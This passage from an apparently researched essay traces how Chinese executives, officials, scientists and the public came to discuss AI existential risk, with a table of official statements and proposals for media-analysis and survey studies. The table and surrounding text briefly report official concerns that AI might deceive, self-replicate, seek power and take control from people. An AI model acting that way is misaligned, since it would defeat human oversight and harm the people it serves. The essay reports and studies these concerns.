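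Kai-Fu Lee also changed his position, though not as far. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024) lists him among several prominent figures who wanted companies to devote a minimum share of staff or money to AI safety, ranging from 10 to 20 per cent. Because some executives changed their positions, the years after 2022 are a weaker test of their influence than they first appear.

Officials also became more explicit, though they had not been silent before. Concordia AI's report covers the two early 2024 entries below, and *AI Safety in China #23* covers the revised law of 2025.

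| Date | Document or speaker | Position on the danger |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council's AI plan | AI should develop in a "safe, reliable and controllable" way |
| 2018 | White paper by a state electronics standards institute | AI systems that may threaten humans need regulation and assessment |
| 2019 | White paper by TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee | Autonomous algorithms might improve themselves |
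| January 2024 | Premier Li Qiang at Davos | AI must not cross certain "red lines", to avoid existential risks |
| February 2024 | TC260 standard for generative AI | Deception and self-replication are long-term risks, but no concrete measures |
| September 2024 | TC260 safety framework | AI might seek power and try to take control from people |
| October 2025 | Revised Cybersecurity Law | More monitoring and assessment of AI risks |

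The September 2024 entry is the table's clearest official statement of superintelligence risk, and it came from a committee that had already raised part of the idea five years earlier. Official action has also lagged behind such statements. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China's new AI safety institute was a coalition of existing bodies, meant partly to represent the country abroad, and did not appear to be set up to test advanced models itself.

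The party's press is better evidence of what a respectable person could say. In late 2023 Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had briefed Xi Jinping and other leaders on AI in 2018, wrote articles for newspapers under the Central Party School and the party's Publicity Department. According to Concordia AI, he noted the risk that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity". Readers who saw this in a party newspaper were unlikely to consider it a fringe idea.

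Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, seems to have shifted his position further. In 2017 he complained that people kept turning to a physicist who studied black holes and had never worked on AI for predictions of the end of humanity. By spring 2024 he was warning members of China's top political advisory body about losing control of AI.

The launch of ChatGPT is the obvious rival explanation. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI says in the Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* that discussion took off in 2023, after the launch. That year, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed the extinction statement, and the British government held a summit on AI safety, which China attended. Even very influential sceptics might have lost the argument under those conditions, so their failure to keep the subject out of discussion in 2023 is weak evidence of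 how much influence they had in 2018.

A more informative paper appeared in 2021, before ChatGPT, when Liu Yuqing, Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and colleagues published *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* in a Chinese engineering journal. They warned that humanity might face major safety risks once AGI arrived, and traced these to models nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and autonomous consciousness that nobody can control. They proposed judging a system by its abilities, motives and behaviour, and setting strict limits on its underlying values. Ma's confidence and Lee's lists of missing abilities had not made it embarrassing for leading Chinese scientists to plan for AGI.

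Changes in public opinion are harder to trace. Concordia AI reports a March 2024 poll by The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, in which 63 per cent of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. Over two-thirds of respondents were under 35, the poll did not define "loss of control", and no earlier poll with the same question exists for comparison.

Zeng and Sun (2023) found in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* that most of their Chinese respondents saw an existential risk in strong AI and wanted it developed anyway. If people can believe in the danger and still want the technology, their enthusiasm for AI doesn't show that the executives, or anyone else, had persuaded them that the fear was silly.

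### Data that could settle it

Further research could follow the example of Tsimpoukis, who collected 13,795 French newspaper articles and about 3.6 million posts on X, sorted them by subject, and used a program to identify the people and organisations that newspapers often named together. A similar study of Chinese articles from 2014 to 2022 could check whether Lee and Ma, or Hawking, Wang and the State Council, appeared in those about superintelligence.

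This method would measure framing better than ridicule, which is easier to see in replies. A researcher could collect dated posts that raise the possibility of extinction and record whether people replied with arguments, agreement or laughter. If the executives taught people to laugh at the idea, laughter should have become more common after their statements, and the people who laughed should often have cited them. If laughter was already as common in 2015, Wang and the films are more likely causes.

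Such a study would need many more posts than anyone has yet coded. The share of Zhihu answers expressing fears for humanity was probably 23 per cent in Mao and Shi-Kupfer's sample, which had 372 answers covering six years. If that share fell to 18 per cent after one of Lee's articles, a researcher would need about 1,000 answers from before the article and 1,000 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

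August 2019 would be a better period to study than the summer of 2017, because no famous Go match or national plan coincided with Ma's appearance in Shanghai. But everyone who heard Ma that day also heard Musk, which makes Ma's influence hard to isolate.

To isolate the effect of the speaker, researchers could show Chinese participants the same dismissal of superintelligence, attribute it at random to Lee, to a professor, to an official or to nobody, and then ask whether a person who worries about extinction sounds sensible. This would show how much Lee's name influences participants now, but people who have used ChatGPT or its Chinese rivals for years may not react as they would have in 2017. The only evidence from that period is old posts, and those that censors deleted are probably lost unless Weibo, WeChat and Zhihu kept copies.
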